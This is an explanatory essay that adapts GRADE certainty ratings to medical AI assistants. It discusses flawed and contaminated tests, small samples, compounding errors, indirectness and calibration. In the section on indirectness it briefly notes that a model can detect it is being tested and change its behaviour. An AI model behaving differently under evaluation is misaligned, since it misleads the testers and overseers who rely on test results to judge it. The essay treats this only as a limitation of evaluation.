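In *Certainty of the Global Burden of Disease 2019 Modelled Prevalence Estimates* (2023), Muñoz Laguna, Puhan and colleagues applied the guidance to estimates of back pain, neck pain and knee arthritis in five countries. The estimates came from a project that estimates disease prevalence in 204 countries and territories. The project publishes a list of its sources, so they could retrieve and assess all 72 entries they identified. They rated the certainty as low, mainly because many of the studies were unrepresentative or used poor definitions. They found that the project had no neck pain study from Australia, Canada or Switzerland, and that it had filed an Austrian study under Australia.

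### What is missing with a language model

Nobody could find a misfiled Austrian study in a language model this way. The model is trained on an enormous amount of text, and most developers don't publish a full list of it. Even with a full list, a reviewer would struggle to say which documents led to the claim "The drug lowers relapse". A language model consists of equations, but the billions of numbers in them have no labels such as "baseline risk" or "rate of infection", so a panel can't look up the baseline risk that the assistant assumed, or halve it to see what happens.

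Brozek and colleagues call a model a "black box" when its structure is too opaque for others to adapt. They also note that people usually know much less about someone else's model than about their own. This applies to nearly everyone who uses a language model, because they are using one that someone else built.

When an assistant searches before it answers, a reviewer can list and rate the documents it retrieved. The reviewer can also remove one and ask again, which is a crude test of how much the answer depends on it. However, the model can still draw on its training. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims matched none of the pages the assistant had cited or retrieved.

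That leaves the credibility of the model itself, which users have to judge mostly from tests. Medicine also relies on treatments whose mechanism is unknown; doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for appraising medical prediction models, separates the quality of a model's development from the risk of bias in its evaluation. It compares development to manufacturing a drug, which happens once, and evaluation to the studies of that drug, which can happen many times. A sound evaluation can give trustworthy figures even for a badly built model. By the same logic, testers can establish a reliable record for a language model that nobody can inspect. GRADE's reasons for rating down help to distinguish such a record from a worthless one, which testers can also report.

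### Bias: flawed and contaminated tests

Bias in a test of an AI system makes the system look more or less accurate than it is. Moons and colleagues ask 18 questions about an evaluation, and several apply directly to AI systems. Did the testers judge the model on any data they had not used to build it? If they split one set of data into training and test cases, did they keep the two apart? Failing to keep them apart is called data leakage, and it usually inflates the score.

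PROBAST+AI covers models that estimate a patient's probability of having or developing a condition. According to Ye, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), it does not apply to assistants that answer questions in prose. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* describes their alternative, for studies in which people judge a language model's answers. Its users check where the questions came from, whether the model could have seen them in training, who wrote the reference answers, and whether the researchers assessed all of the model's answers or only the best ones. They also check for blinding, as reviewers of drug trials do, which here means that the judges didn't know which answers came from a machine.

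The tool is promising but new. When pairs of doctors tried it on 16 studies, they agreed on 86% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.70, but kappa was only 0.30 for whether researchers had selected the model's answers fairly.

*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (2026), a review of 11 studies, includes examples of these faults. One team chose the version of its model that scored best on the test data, so the test was no longer an independent check. Another used ChatGPT's output, corrected by people, as the reference answers. In a third study, six of the ten judges were also authors.

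Contamination is harder to detect. If a test uses trials that experts have already appraised in published reviews, the experts' verdicts may have been in the model's training data. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own test and notes that recalled text is hard to distinguish from fresh reasoning. Through recall, an assistant could do well on old drugs but poorly on a relapse drug whose trials came out last month.

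Many such tests concern systematic reviews, where language models help to select articles and extract data. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, 2026) examined 229 studies that covered 440 tasks. Researchers typically reword their instructions to the model until the results improve. If they do this on the same articles they later use for the test, the score will be too high. Setting the test articles aside before adjusting anything guards against this, but for 99.8% of the tasks the researchers did not report having done so. They still claimed that the model was ready for practical use in 47.5% of tasks, nearly always with qualifications.

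Some of those teams may have locked the test set without mentioning it. Lai and colleagues rated 60.6% of their assessments as low risk, so they did not consider the whole field unsound. But a reader can't tell which tests were careful, and so has reason to lower the rating for nearly all of them.

Even a test without any of these faults can use questions unlike those that doctors ask. The next section, on indirectness, covers this problem.

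### Imprecision: too few test cases

Suppose a hospital asks the assistant 300 questions and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is p, and the questions are independent of one another, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest error rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is given by

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The assistant could still be wrong about once in every hundred answers. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives a rough upper limit on the error rate.

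Many medical tests of language models are far smaller than this. The studies in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (2026) ranged from 4,786 patients down to 6 invented cases. A perfect score on 6 cases is compatible with an error rate of 39%. One of the Alzheimer's studies used 3 cases, and a perfect score there would be compatible with an error rate of 63%.

Whether 300 cases are enough depends on the threshold, as it did with baricitinib. A hospital that can accept 5 errors in 100 can be confident after 300 answers without an error, but one that can accept only 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000. The cases also have to differ from one another, because a hospital would learn little more from 300 rewordings of a question about the relapse drug than from asking it once.

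Moons and colleagues warn against confusing imprecision with bias, and AskTrip's failure rate illustrates the difference. Staff counted 13 failures in 1,500 answers, which gives a range of roughly 0.5% to 1.5% when only chance is considered. If they had also counted the answers they thought were not quite good enough, the rate would have been 1.7%, which is outside that range. The definition of a failure therefore matters more here than the number of answers, and reviewing more answers would not settle which definition to use.

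### Publication bias: missing failures

Researchers can leave out disappointing tests of AI systems just as sponsors leave out disappointing trials. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* (2026) notes that failed prompts, unsafe outputs, comparisons that showed no difference and repeat runs that went badly may go unreported. A failed run of a language model costs very little to repeat and may leave nothing behind, whereas a failed drug trial at least leaves patients, staff and often a registration.

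Small tests make the problem worse. Suppose many teams each give 20 questions to a system that is right 80% of the time. About one team in five will get a score of 90% or better by luck. If only those teams publish, readers will see several apparently independent studies that all overstate the system's accuracy.

For antidepressants, researchers could compare the journals with the FDA's files. AI tests rarely have an equivalent to those files. The nearest substitute is a protocol, written in advance, that states which tests the team will run. The studies that Lai and colleagues examined averaged 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale for how completely they reported protocol information. Brozek and colleagues advise lower confidence in a model when someone strongly suspects that similar models exist but can't obtain them. The same advice makes sense for a record that includes only the tests a developer chose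 to release.

### Where an unsourced claim should start

GRADE's starting level normally depends on the type of study. For modelled evidence, *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening* started from the lowest rating among the model's main inputs. An AI claim with no source has no inputs that anyone can rate, so by that reasoning it should start at very low, like an expert's opinion that a panel can't trace to any evidence.

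There is some evidence for treating a model's unsourced claims with more suspicion. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* scored the factual accuracy of claims in ChatGPT's answers. Claims supported by their own citations averaged 3.47, claims supported only by pages that ChatGPT had retrieved but not cited averaged 3.33, and claims that matched no page averaged 2.84. Accuracy seems to depend much more on having a source than on citing it. The comparison is observational, though, and the claims that an assistant makes without a source may be harder or vaguer to begin with.

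The objection to starting at "very low" is that the label may be false. "Very low" means that the truth is likely to be substantially different from the estimate, which poorly describes a system that has been right on 96% of similar questions. Doctors routinely act on laboratory results without asking for a citation, because the test has a good record. A model's measured record should therefore be able to raise the rating.

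The assistant's track record has to come from questions similar to the one at hand. Suppose 450 of the hospital's 500 questions were about common drugs, 50 were about rare ones, and all 20 errors were about rare drugs. The assistant was then right every time on common drugs and 60% of the time on rare ones. If the relapse drug is rare, the relevant accuracy is 60% rather than the overall 96%.

The value of the assistant's record also depends on what the hospital's staff used as the right answer. If they checked the assistant against published reviews, the record measures how often it repeats the literature correctly. If the literature on the relapse drug consists of two case reports, an answer that repeats it perfectly is still supported by only those two reports. Such a record can raise the rating of an unsourced claim towards that of the evidence it presumably repeats, but never above it.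 A higher rating would require a record of predictions that later trials confirmed.

A reasonable rule, then, is to start an unsourced claim at very low certainty and raise it one level if the system has a good record on the same kind of question, from tests that were sound, large enough and fully reported. The one-level increase is a convention, since GRADE has no method for converting a percentage of correct answers into a level of certainty, and nobody has shown what the conversion should be. For an important decision, it's usually better to find the evidence behind the claim and rate that instead. A later section covers the separate research on how much weight to give the assistant's own statement of how sure it is.

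### Errors across many steps

GRADE's ceiling for modelled evidence depends on the weakest input. That is too generous for an answer that needs many steps to be right. Suppose the assistant reads the twenty trials of the relapse drug and takes two numbers from each, the relapses with the drug and the relapses without it. If it gets each number right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all forty are right is

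0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

The full set of forty numbers is more likely than not to contain a mistake, even though the weakest step is 98% reliable. For a 95% chance that all forty are right, each step would have to be about 99.87% reliable. A tester would need about 2,300 steps without an error to show that, using the rule that the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free cases.

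Errors are often correlated. If the assistant misreads one table because of its layout, it may misread every table with that layout. When errors cluster, more runs are correct, but the bad runs contain more mistakes. With 98% reliability at each of forty steps, the chance of a perfect run could be as high as 98%, if all the errors fall in the same runs, or as low as 20%, if no run has more than one error.

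Whether one error matters depends on how the steps fit together. The trial results go into an average, so a single wrong number may hardly change it, and "The drug lowers relapse" could easily still be true. But if the assistant has to calculate a dose by identifying the drug, finding the dose per kilogram, converting the patient's weight and adjusting for kidney function, a mistake at any step can make the final dose wrong.

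Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured where errors enter in three "deep research" systems. In these systems, some AI agents search and summarise, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles a cited report. The researchers compared each agent's sentences only with the material that agent had received, to avoid blaming it for mistakes made earlier in the process. They counted unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations as mistakes.

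Agents that summarised one document at a time did best. In a system called MS-Agent, their summaries had mistakes in 0.9% of sentences, while the chapters that an agent wrote from many notes had mistakes in 61.6%. In Nvidia's AI-Q, summaries that covered all the results of a search had mistakes in 62.0% of sentences, and the notes based on them had mistakes in 70.8%.

Multiplying such rates would predict the final report poorly, because the orchestrator doesn't use everything it receives. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports to the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation faults. These figures are approximate because they come from 20 research questions, and the language model used as the judge matched human verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences.

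They still suggest that a person with limited time should check the final text against the original sources. The researchers also told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. They gave it passages from the sources instead of other agents' notes, which removed a step where errors could enter. Together, these two changes led to a 5% increase in the share of claims supported by their citations, with no loss in report quality.

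## Indirectness: evidence from one setting used in another

A trial of the relapse drug could be large, unbiased and fully reported, and still not answer the doctor's question. Its participants might all have been under 50 while the doctor's patients are over 70, or it might have lasted three months while the doctor wants to know about the next three years. GRADE calls this kind of mismatch indirectness.

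A panel's target question has four parts: the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. The doctor's question might be whether, for people over 70 who have recovered from the illness, a year on the new drug prevents more hospital stays than a year on the old one. To find mismatches, the panel compares each part with what the researchers actually did, which may differ from what they planned. For example, a trial meant for all patients may have enrolled only low-risk ones.

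*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) says the panel should judge, for each substantial mismatch, how likely it is that the size of the effect would differ substantially between the studies and the target. The more likely that is, the stronger the case for rating down. The usual reduction is one level, but two are possible, mainly when the studies measured a surrogate outcome, which stands in for the outcome that matters, as bone density does for fractures.

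Most differences between patients do not justify rating down the evidence. Age, ethnic background and other illnesses seldom change a treatment's relative effect, so a panel will normally assume that results from 40-year-olds apply to 70-year-olds. If the trials included both age groups, the panel can check this by comparing their results. Otherwise it has to reason from biology or from similar diseases, which Guyatt and colleagues consider less secure.

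Indirectness more often comes from the comparison treatment. Eight trials of newer antipsychotic drugs compared them with an older drug, haloperidol, at 20 mg a day, well above the recommended dose. That made the new drugs look easier to tolerate than they would have against a sensible dose.

Whether evidence is direct can also depend on who is using it. Researchers in Norway, Poland and Sweden studied more than 84,000 people, some of whom were invited to a screening colonoscopy. The invitation lowered the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, but many people did not respond to it, and in Poland only 33% took part. In an analysis of the Norwegian data, having the colonoscopy lowered the risk by an estimated 45%, although that figure is more open to bias. The 18% figure is direct evidence for a health ministry that wants to know what a screening programme would achieve, but indirect evidence for a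 patient who has already decided to attend.

### Antibodies for a virus that had changed

Sotrovimab and the combination casirivimab-imdevimab are antibody drugs for COVID-19 that bind to the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. Medical News Today reported the pooled results of four randomised trials of casirivimab-imdevimab in 4,722 patients with non-severe illness. The treatment lowered the risk of hospital admission by 71%, or 29 fewer admissions per 1,000 patients. The World Health Organization (WHO) conditionally recommended both treatments.

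Then the omicron variants, which had a different spike protein, replaced the earlier ones. In laboratory tests, the antibodies were much worse at neutralising them. Nobody had run a trial in patients with the new variants, but WHO's panel replaced its conditional recommendations for the drugs with a strong recommendation against them, according to The BMJ's *WHO strongly advises against antibody treatments for covid-19 patients*.

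*A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues, 2020), which WHO has updated many times since, describes the trial evidence on sotrovimab as accurate but no longer applicable, because hardly anyone was still catching the variants that the trial patients had.

The panel treated a failed laboratory test as enough to rule out a benefit, because an antibody that cannot neutralise the virus in a dish is very unlikely to help a patient. It would not recommend any new antibody until it had been tested in trials, because one that works in a dish may still fail in people.

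The same change in the virus did not weaken the evidence for another drug, molnupiravir. Molnupiravir acts on the enzyme that the virus uses to copy its genes, and that enzyme was unchanged in the new variants, so the panel kept using the older trials.

### Warfarin trials and heart valves

Indirect evidence can also be better than direct evidence. Some people on dialysis for kidney failure need a new heart valve. Unlike a valve made from animal tissue, a mechanical valve requires lifelong treatment with a blood thinner, usually warfarin. The choice therefore depends partly on how much extra bleeding a mechanical valve would cause.

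Studies comparing mechanical and tissue valves in dialysis patients gave only very low certainty evidence about one important kind of bleeding, and their survival results conflict. *Long-Term Outcomes of Bioprosthetic or Mechanical Valve Replacement in End-Stage Renal Disease* found fewer deaths with tissue valves in a national database, whereas earlier studies found similar survival with both.

A review team therefore looked for trials of warfarin in other people and pooled five randomised trials that compared it with a placebo. People on warfarin bled 2.99 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.13). The team rated the evidence down once because the patients were different, and concluded with moderate certainty that mechanical valves increase bleeding.

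The team had to assume that warfarin causes the extra bleeding and that it multiplies the risk about as much in dialysis patients as in others. The two groups could still differ in how often they bleed. If 4 in 100 dialysis patients with tissue valves bled in a year, the ratio would suggest about 12 in 100 with mechanical valves.

### Fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors wanted to suppress these beats because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is often fatal. The drug flecainide was very good at suppressing them. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* describes a 1983 study in which one dose stopped every extra beat in all 35 patients for at least an hour.

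The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Its researchers enrolled 1,498 people who had had a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. They gave 755 of them flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and the other 743 a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the researchers stopped the trial early, after following participants for an average of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs as with the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). It also reports that the risk of death from a disturbed heart rhythm was 3.6 times as high. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended.

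Rating down the evidence would have helped only a little here. Lowering high-certainty evidence by two levels makes it low-certainty, and reviewers using GRADE's standard wording would then write that the drugs "may" prevent deaths. A doctor reading that would know the benefit was uncertain but would have no warning that the drugs might kill.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then made the opposite mistake by applying CAST's result to people with other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle, for whom there was no direct evidence of harm. Guyatt and colleagues generally expect a drug's harms to be similar from one illness to another, but a harm that depends on damage from a heart attack may be an exception.

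### Four parts of a question about a model

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to give its doctors the AI research assistant. It wants to know whether doctors who ask the current version about their own patients choose the right drug more often than doctors who look up the answer themselves. A developer's published test score is usually evidence about a different question, and the four parts help show where the two questions differ.

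| Part | Mismatch in a drug trial | Chance that a panel rates down | Mismatch in a test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults studied, children treated | Low | Tidy exam questions instead of real ones |
| Intervention | Different dose, or an older device | Intermediate | Older version, or different instructions |
| Comparison | Placebo instead of the best existing drug | Substantial | No baseline, or a weak one |
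| Outcome | Bone density instead of fractures | High | Test score instead of a good decision |

The third column follows *Core GRADE 5*, and the last is an analogy that the rest of this section tests.

An exam question lists the symptoms in order and includes everything that matters, which patients rarely do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66. A test that supplies the history therefore leaves out much of the work of diagnosis. *RealSWE* (2026) found a similar difference in programming, where people's requests to coding assistants were mostly casual commands, while those in a standard test were mostly formal statements.

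The counterpart of the drug is everything that shapes the answer, including the model's version, its instructions and what it remembers about the user. Testers usually ask each question of a model with no memory of earlier conversations. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports that when 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini asked test questions through their own accounts, the same question could get markedly different answers.

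Evidence can be indirect because of the comparison a study makes. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial in which users of a therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. This is direct evidence for someone whose only alternative is to wait, but indirect for someone who could see a therapist instead.

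User ratings are a common but apparently poor surrogate outcome. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people each worked on three tasks with one of six models, after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated the model's capability. The quality of the joint work depended only on the model's true capability. People's impressions of the model changed afterwards depending on whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. These changes had no clear link to the quality of the work.

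### How well tests predicted results with people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared test results with real use in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten short cases, such as one about a sudden severe headache, and agreed on what each patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to work through the cases with one of three language models or with any source they would normally use, and collected 600 responses for each group.

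Given the full cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than people without a model at choosing the course of action, and worse at naming conditions.

Information was lost both from person to model and from model to person. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out something important. The models' replies included a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. Two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

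Neither of the usual substitutes for testing with people would have predicted this. The models' scores on 236 matching questions from medical licensing exams were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their scores at naming conditions were unrelated to the real participants' scores.

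More realistic simulation may not fix the problem. *UXBench Pro* (2026) gave simulated users examples of what real users had written. The wording became more lifelike for 11 of 12 models, but on each measure of how users give feedback, only 3 of 10 models improved. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), real users of a research tool found errors that automated judges had missed.

As with the colonoscopies, the two figures in the study by Bean and colleagues apply to different situations. A doctor who types in a complete and accurate history could expect roughly the 94.9%. A health service that plans to offer a chatbot to the public needs the lower figure. Even that figure is somewhat indirect evidence, because the participants were acting out cases and were not ill or frightened.

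A system that takes the history itself may avoid some of these failures. Google's AMIE, a chatbot, interviews patients before they see a doctor. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that with real patients in a primary care clinic, AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and its treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that the doctors who watched every chat never had to stop one for safety reasons, although they corrected or added to as many as six. With only 98 patients, the true rate of safety stops could still be about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients fared better than they would have without AMIE. It also took place at only one hospital, and Google's parent company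 funded it.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of a health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied each in 16 ways, for 960 answers. They required the chatbot to answer with a single letter from A to D and forbade follow-up questions. The chatbot failed to send 52% of emergencies to an emergency department. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect normal use, because the chatbot is meant for people who answer follow-up questions.

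Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether the exam format contributed to the measured triage failures. They did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so they used other leading models. Their first study used 17 of their own cases. Five models were right 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% when the messages read like a patient's and the models could answer freely. On one asthma case, three of the models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, and in every run when they could write an answer.

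That seemed to support OpenAI, but the second study suggested the opposite. It tested six models on the original 60 cases and changed only the format.

| Format | Answers within the accepted range, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter required | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, letter required | 84.4% | 21% |

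The 50% comes from only four cases. All of those free answers told the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring counted as one level too low. Many also depended on the patient checking something and reporting back, which isn't possible in a single-message test. The scoring may explain much of the difference, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their design cannot fully separate the effect of scoring from a change in the advice itself.

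A model may also detect that it is being tested and, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues note, can change its behaviour when it does. The test results are then less direct evidence of how the model behaves in use.

### When a new version replaces the one tested

Developers replace their models every few months. A hospital that tested one version of the research assistant may end up using another, much as doctors in 2022 ended up treating a different COVID variant. Blood sugar sensors are a closer parallel. They have changed so quickly that guideline panels must either exclude studies of obsolete sensors or include them and lower the certainty of the evidence.

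A newer version of a model is not reliably better at a particular task. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The best model, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and accuracy did not rise overall from older to newer models. Hornick (2026), in *ChatGPT generates more consistent, favorable COPD patient education than other AI models*, quotes a doctor who compared several tools on questions about lung disease and reached the same view. Neither comparison covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better, though a model can improve on average and still get worse at one kind of question.

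The molnupiravir trials remained useful because scientists could show that the enzyme had not changed. But nobody can yet look inside two versions of a language model and confirm that whatever produced the right answers about rare drugs in one is still there in the other. Users may not even know which version they have. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, warns that others can be fully confident of reproducing the exact version of only one of the four models it tested.

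The hospital can repeat its test, though. Suppose the old version answered 96% of 500 questions correctly, and staff put 50 of them, chosen at random, to the new version. If nothing has changed, they should expect about two errors. Ten or more would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries, so staff could then conclude that the old record no longer applies. If there are no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%, which is worse than the old version's 4%. Like the laboratory tests of the antibodies, a small repeat test can therefore show that the old record no longer applies, but can't confirm that it still does. To confirm that, staff would need to repeat most of the 500 questions, including all 50 about rare drugs, where the old version made all its mistakes.

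An AI system's test record applies fully only when its version, instructions and searchable documents all stay the same. After a version change, it would be reasonable to rate certainty down one level until someone repeats the test, and to discard the old record if the system does badly on the repeat.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, so their study is indirect evidence for a health service choosing a chatbot now. The result depended partly on users, who presumably still leave out symptoms and overlook good suggestions. It also depended on whether the model asked for missing information, which newer models may do better. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better.

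### Whether results carry over by default

Clinicians can presume that relative effects carry over between patients because people share most of their biology and researchers have looked for exceptions in a great many trials and found few. Language models have no comparable history of testing.

The presumption also covers only relative effects, which most AI tests do not report. If 10% of the treated patients in a trial relapsed, no panel would assume that 10% will relapse at every clinic. An accuracy of 96% is also an absolute figure, and it depends on how hard the questions were.

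The closest equivalent to a relative effect would be a comparison between two models on the same questions, but these comparisons don't reliably carry over to other settings either. In the first study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 16 percentage points in the exam format. With patient-style messages and free answers, the gap was less than one point. Changing the format affected the models differently, and the average effect reversed direction between the two studies, so a fixed adjustment could not have corrected for it.

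Some evidence suggests that results can carry over between settings. Across the formats in the second study, average accuracy over the 60 cases stayed between 78.7% and 84.4%, and removing the answer rules while keeping the original wording made almost no difference. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* found that a better model led to better work by the people using it. Average accuracy over many varied questions may therefore change by only a few points when the format changes modestly. The asthma case shows that a stable average guarantees little about accuracy on any one kind of question.

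The default for the first row of the table should therefore be reversed for models. In medicine, a panel can ignore a difference between patients unless it has a reason to think the difference matters, but a hospital using a model should assume that a difference between test questions and real ones matters until someone has checked.

Checking is often much easier than for a drug. Within a week or two, the hospital could collect a few hundred questions that its own doctors have asked, put them to the version it plans to use and have a pharmacist mark the answers. That would remove most of the mismatch in the population and the intervention. The comparison and the outcome take longer to check, because the hospital would need a trial to find out whether patients do better when their doctors use the assistant than when they don't.

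## Whether models can say how well supported a claim is

A doctor who has no time to test the research assistant could ask how sure it is. It might reply that it is 90% sure the drug lowers relapse, or that the evidence for this is of low certainty. The percentage expresses confidence that the claim is true, while the "low certainty" rating is a judgement of how well studies support it.

A model's confidence in a claim can differ from how well studies support it, and this is easiest to see when there are no studies. Suppose nobody has tested whether peppermint tea prevents relapse. An assistant could still be 97% confident that it doesn't, because very few drinks prevent any illness, but a GRADE panel would have no evidence to rate. A GRADE rating also expresses confidence, but only as much as the studies justify, and it comes with reasons. A doctor who sees a "low" rating can check whether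 the trials were small, biased or about other patients, but can't do the same for a 97% given without reasons.

### Calibration

Stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the assistant is right. Researchers call this match calibration. Suppose the assistant answers 200 questions and states 90% confidence on 100 of them and 60% on the rest. If it is well calibrated, about 90 answers in the first group and 60 in the second will be right. If only 75 and 58 are right, its confidence is 15 points too high in the first group and 2 points too high in the second. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is

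(100 × 15 + 100 × 2) ÷ 200 = 8.5 points

This average is the expected calibration error, and a perfectly calibrated assistant would score zero.

An assistant can have a calibration error of zero and still be badly overconfident on some kinds of question. The hospital's assistant was right on 96% of 500 questions, but on only 60% of those about rare drugs. If it had stated 96% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated over the 500 questions. An assistant that stated 100% for common drugs and 60% for rare ones would be just as well calibrated and far more useful, because the doctor would know which answers to check.

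*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) describes the stated confidence of language models as weakly calibrated, citing research from 2022 to 2024. The models in that research are now several generations old.

### How often models guess

More recent figures cover a simpler question, which is whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a firm that compares AI models, asks for facts from fields such as law, business and health. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", defined as

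wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The rate therefore covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that got 70 questions right, got 12 wrong and declined 18 would have a rate of 12 ÷ 30, or 40%, although only 12% of its responses were wrong.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In autumn 2026, the hallucination rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, although it answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2.

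Knowing more facts and guessing less are separate abilities, and the published scores for two other models show how the difference affects users. The firm's net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the remaining figures can be calculated.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
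| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Declined or partly right | about 37% | about 10% |
| Right, among clearly right or wrong answers | about 93% | about 76% |

Fable 5.1 supplied more correct facts, but about a quarter of its definite answers were wrong. A doctor who will check every answer might prefer it because it offers more to check, but one who can't check would be safer with Carbon.

The rate of guessing has fallen quickly in some companies' models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate at maximum effort had dropped from 92% to 51% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so figures from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

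A guessing rate doesn't measure calibration, because models don't give a percentage confidence on the test. A model could get a rate of zero by declining every question. The test also measures recall, which is a different task from answering after a literature search. A doctor might still use the rate to decide how seriously to take an unsourced answer. If a model usually declines when it lacks the facts, getting an answer from it is some evidence that the answer is right.

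### Asking a model for a grade

When a model declines to answer, that shows something about its confidence in a fact, but nothing about the studies behind that fact. Tayebi Arasteh tested whether language models can grade the evidence for a medical claim, and whether their internal states contain information about the grade that their answers leave out.

The study drew 45,134 short claims from public medical sources and placed 20,611 of them on a four-level scale from high to very low. It used 22 models with downloadable weights, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Twelve were general models, six were adapted to medicine, and four were trained to reason step by step.

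As a model processes a sentence, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. Tayebi Arasteh used 14,425 graded claims to fit a "linear readout", which predicts a claim's grade from a weighted sum of these activations, and tested it on 3,093 other claims. Separately, Tayebi Arasteh asked each model to state a grade in words, first with no examples and then with eight.

| Method | Correct grades in the test |
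|---|---|
| Linear readout of activations (median model) | 47% |
| Grade stated by the model, no examples (median) | 22% |
| Grade stated by the model, eight examples (median) | 22% |
| Picking a grade at random | 25% |
| Answering "low" every time | 48.5% |

The stated grades barely correlated with the assigned ones (−0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them), while the readout's correlation was 0.34. The 22% excludes six models that produced no usable grades without examples, because they either repeated one answer or did not follow the format. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that nobody should treat these models' stated grades as measures of the strength of evidence.

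The last row of the table is not in the study but follows from its counts, since 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had the grade "low". The readout's 47% is therefore less impressive than the comparison with 25% suggests. A fairer measure is how well the readout ranks claims. Given one claim with a particular grade and one without it, the median readout gave the claim with that grade the higher score for it about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

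The activations contain some information about the grade, but most of it seems to come from the wording of the claims. A simple program that only counted words and strings of letters reached 79% on the same measure, and adding the activations to it made the result worse. Also, when Tayebi Arasteh trained the readout on two of the three grading schemes in the data and tested it on the third, it scored 52%, no better than chance. It had apparently learned how weakly supported claims tend to be phrased in particular sources. The smallest model gave the best readout, which would be odd if the readout depended on medical understanding.
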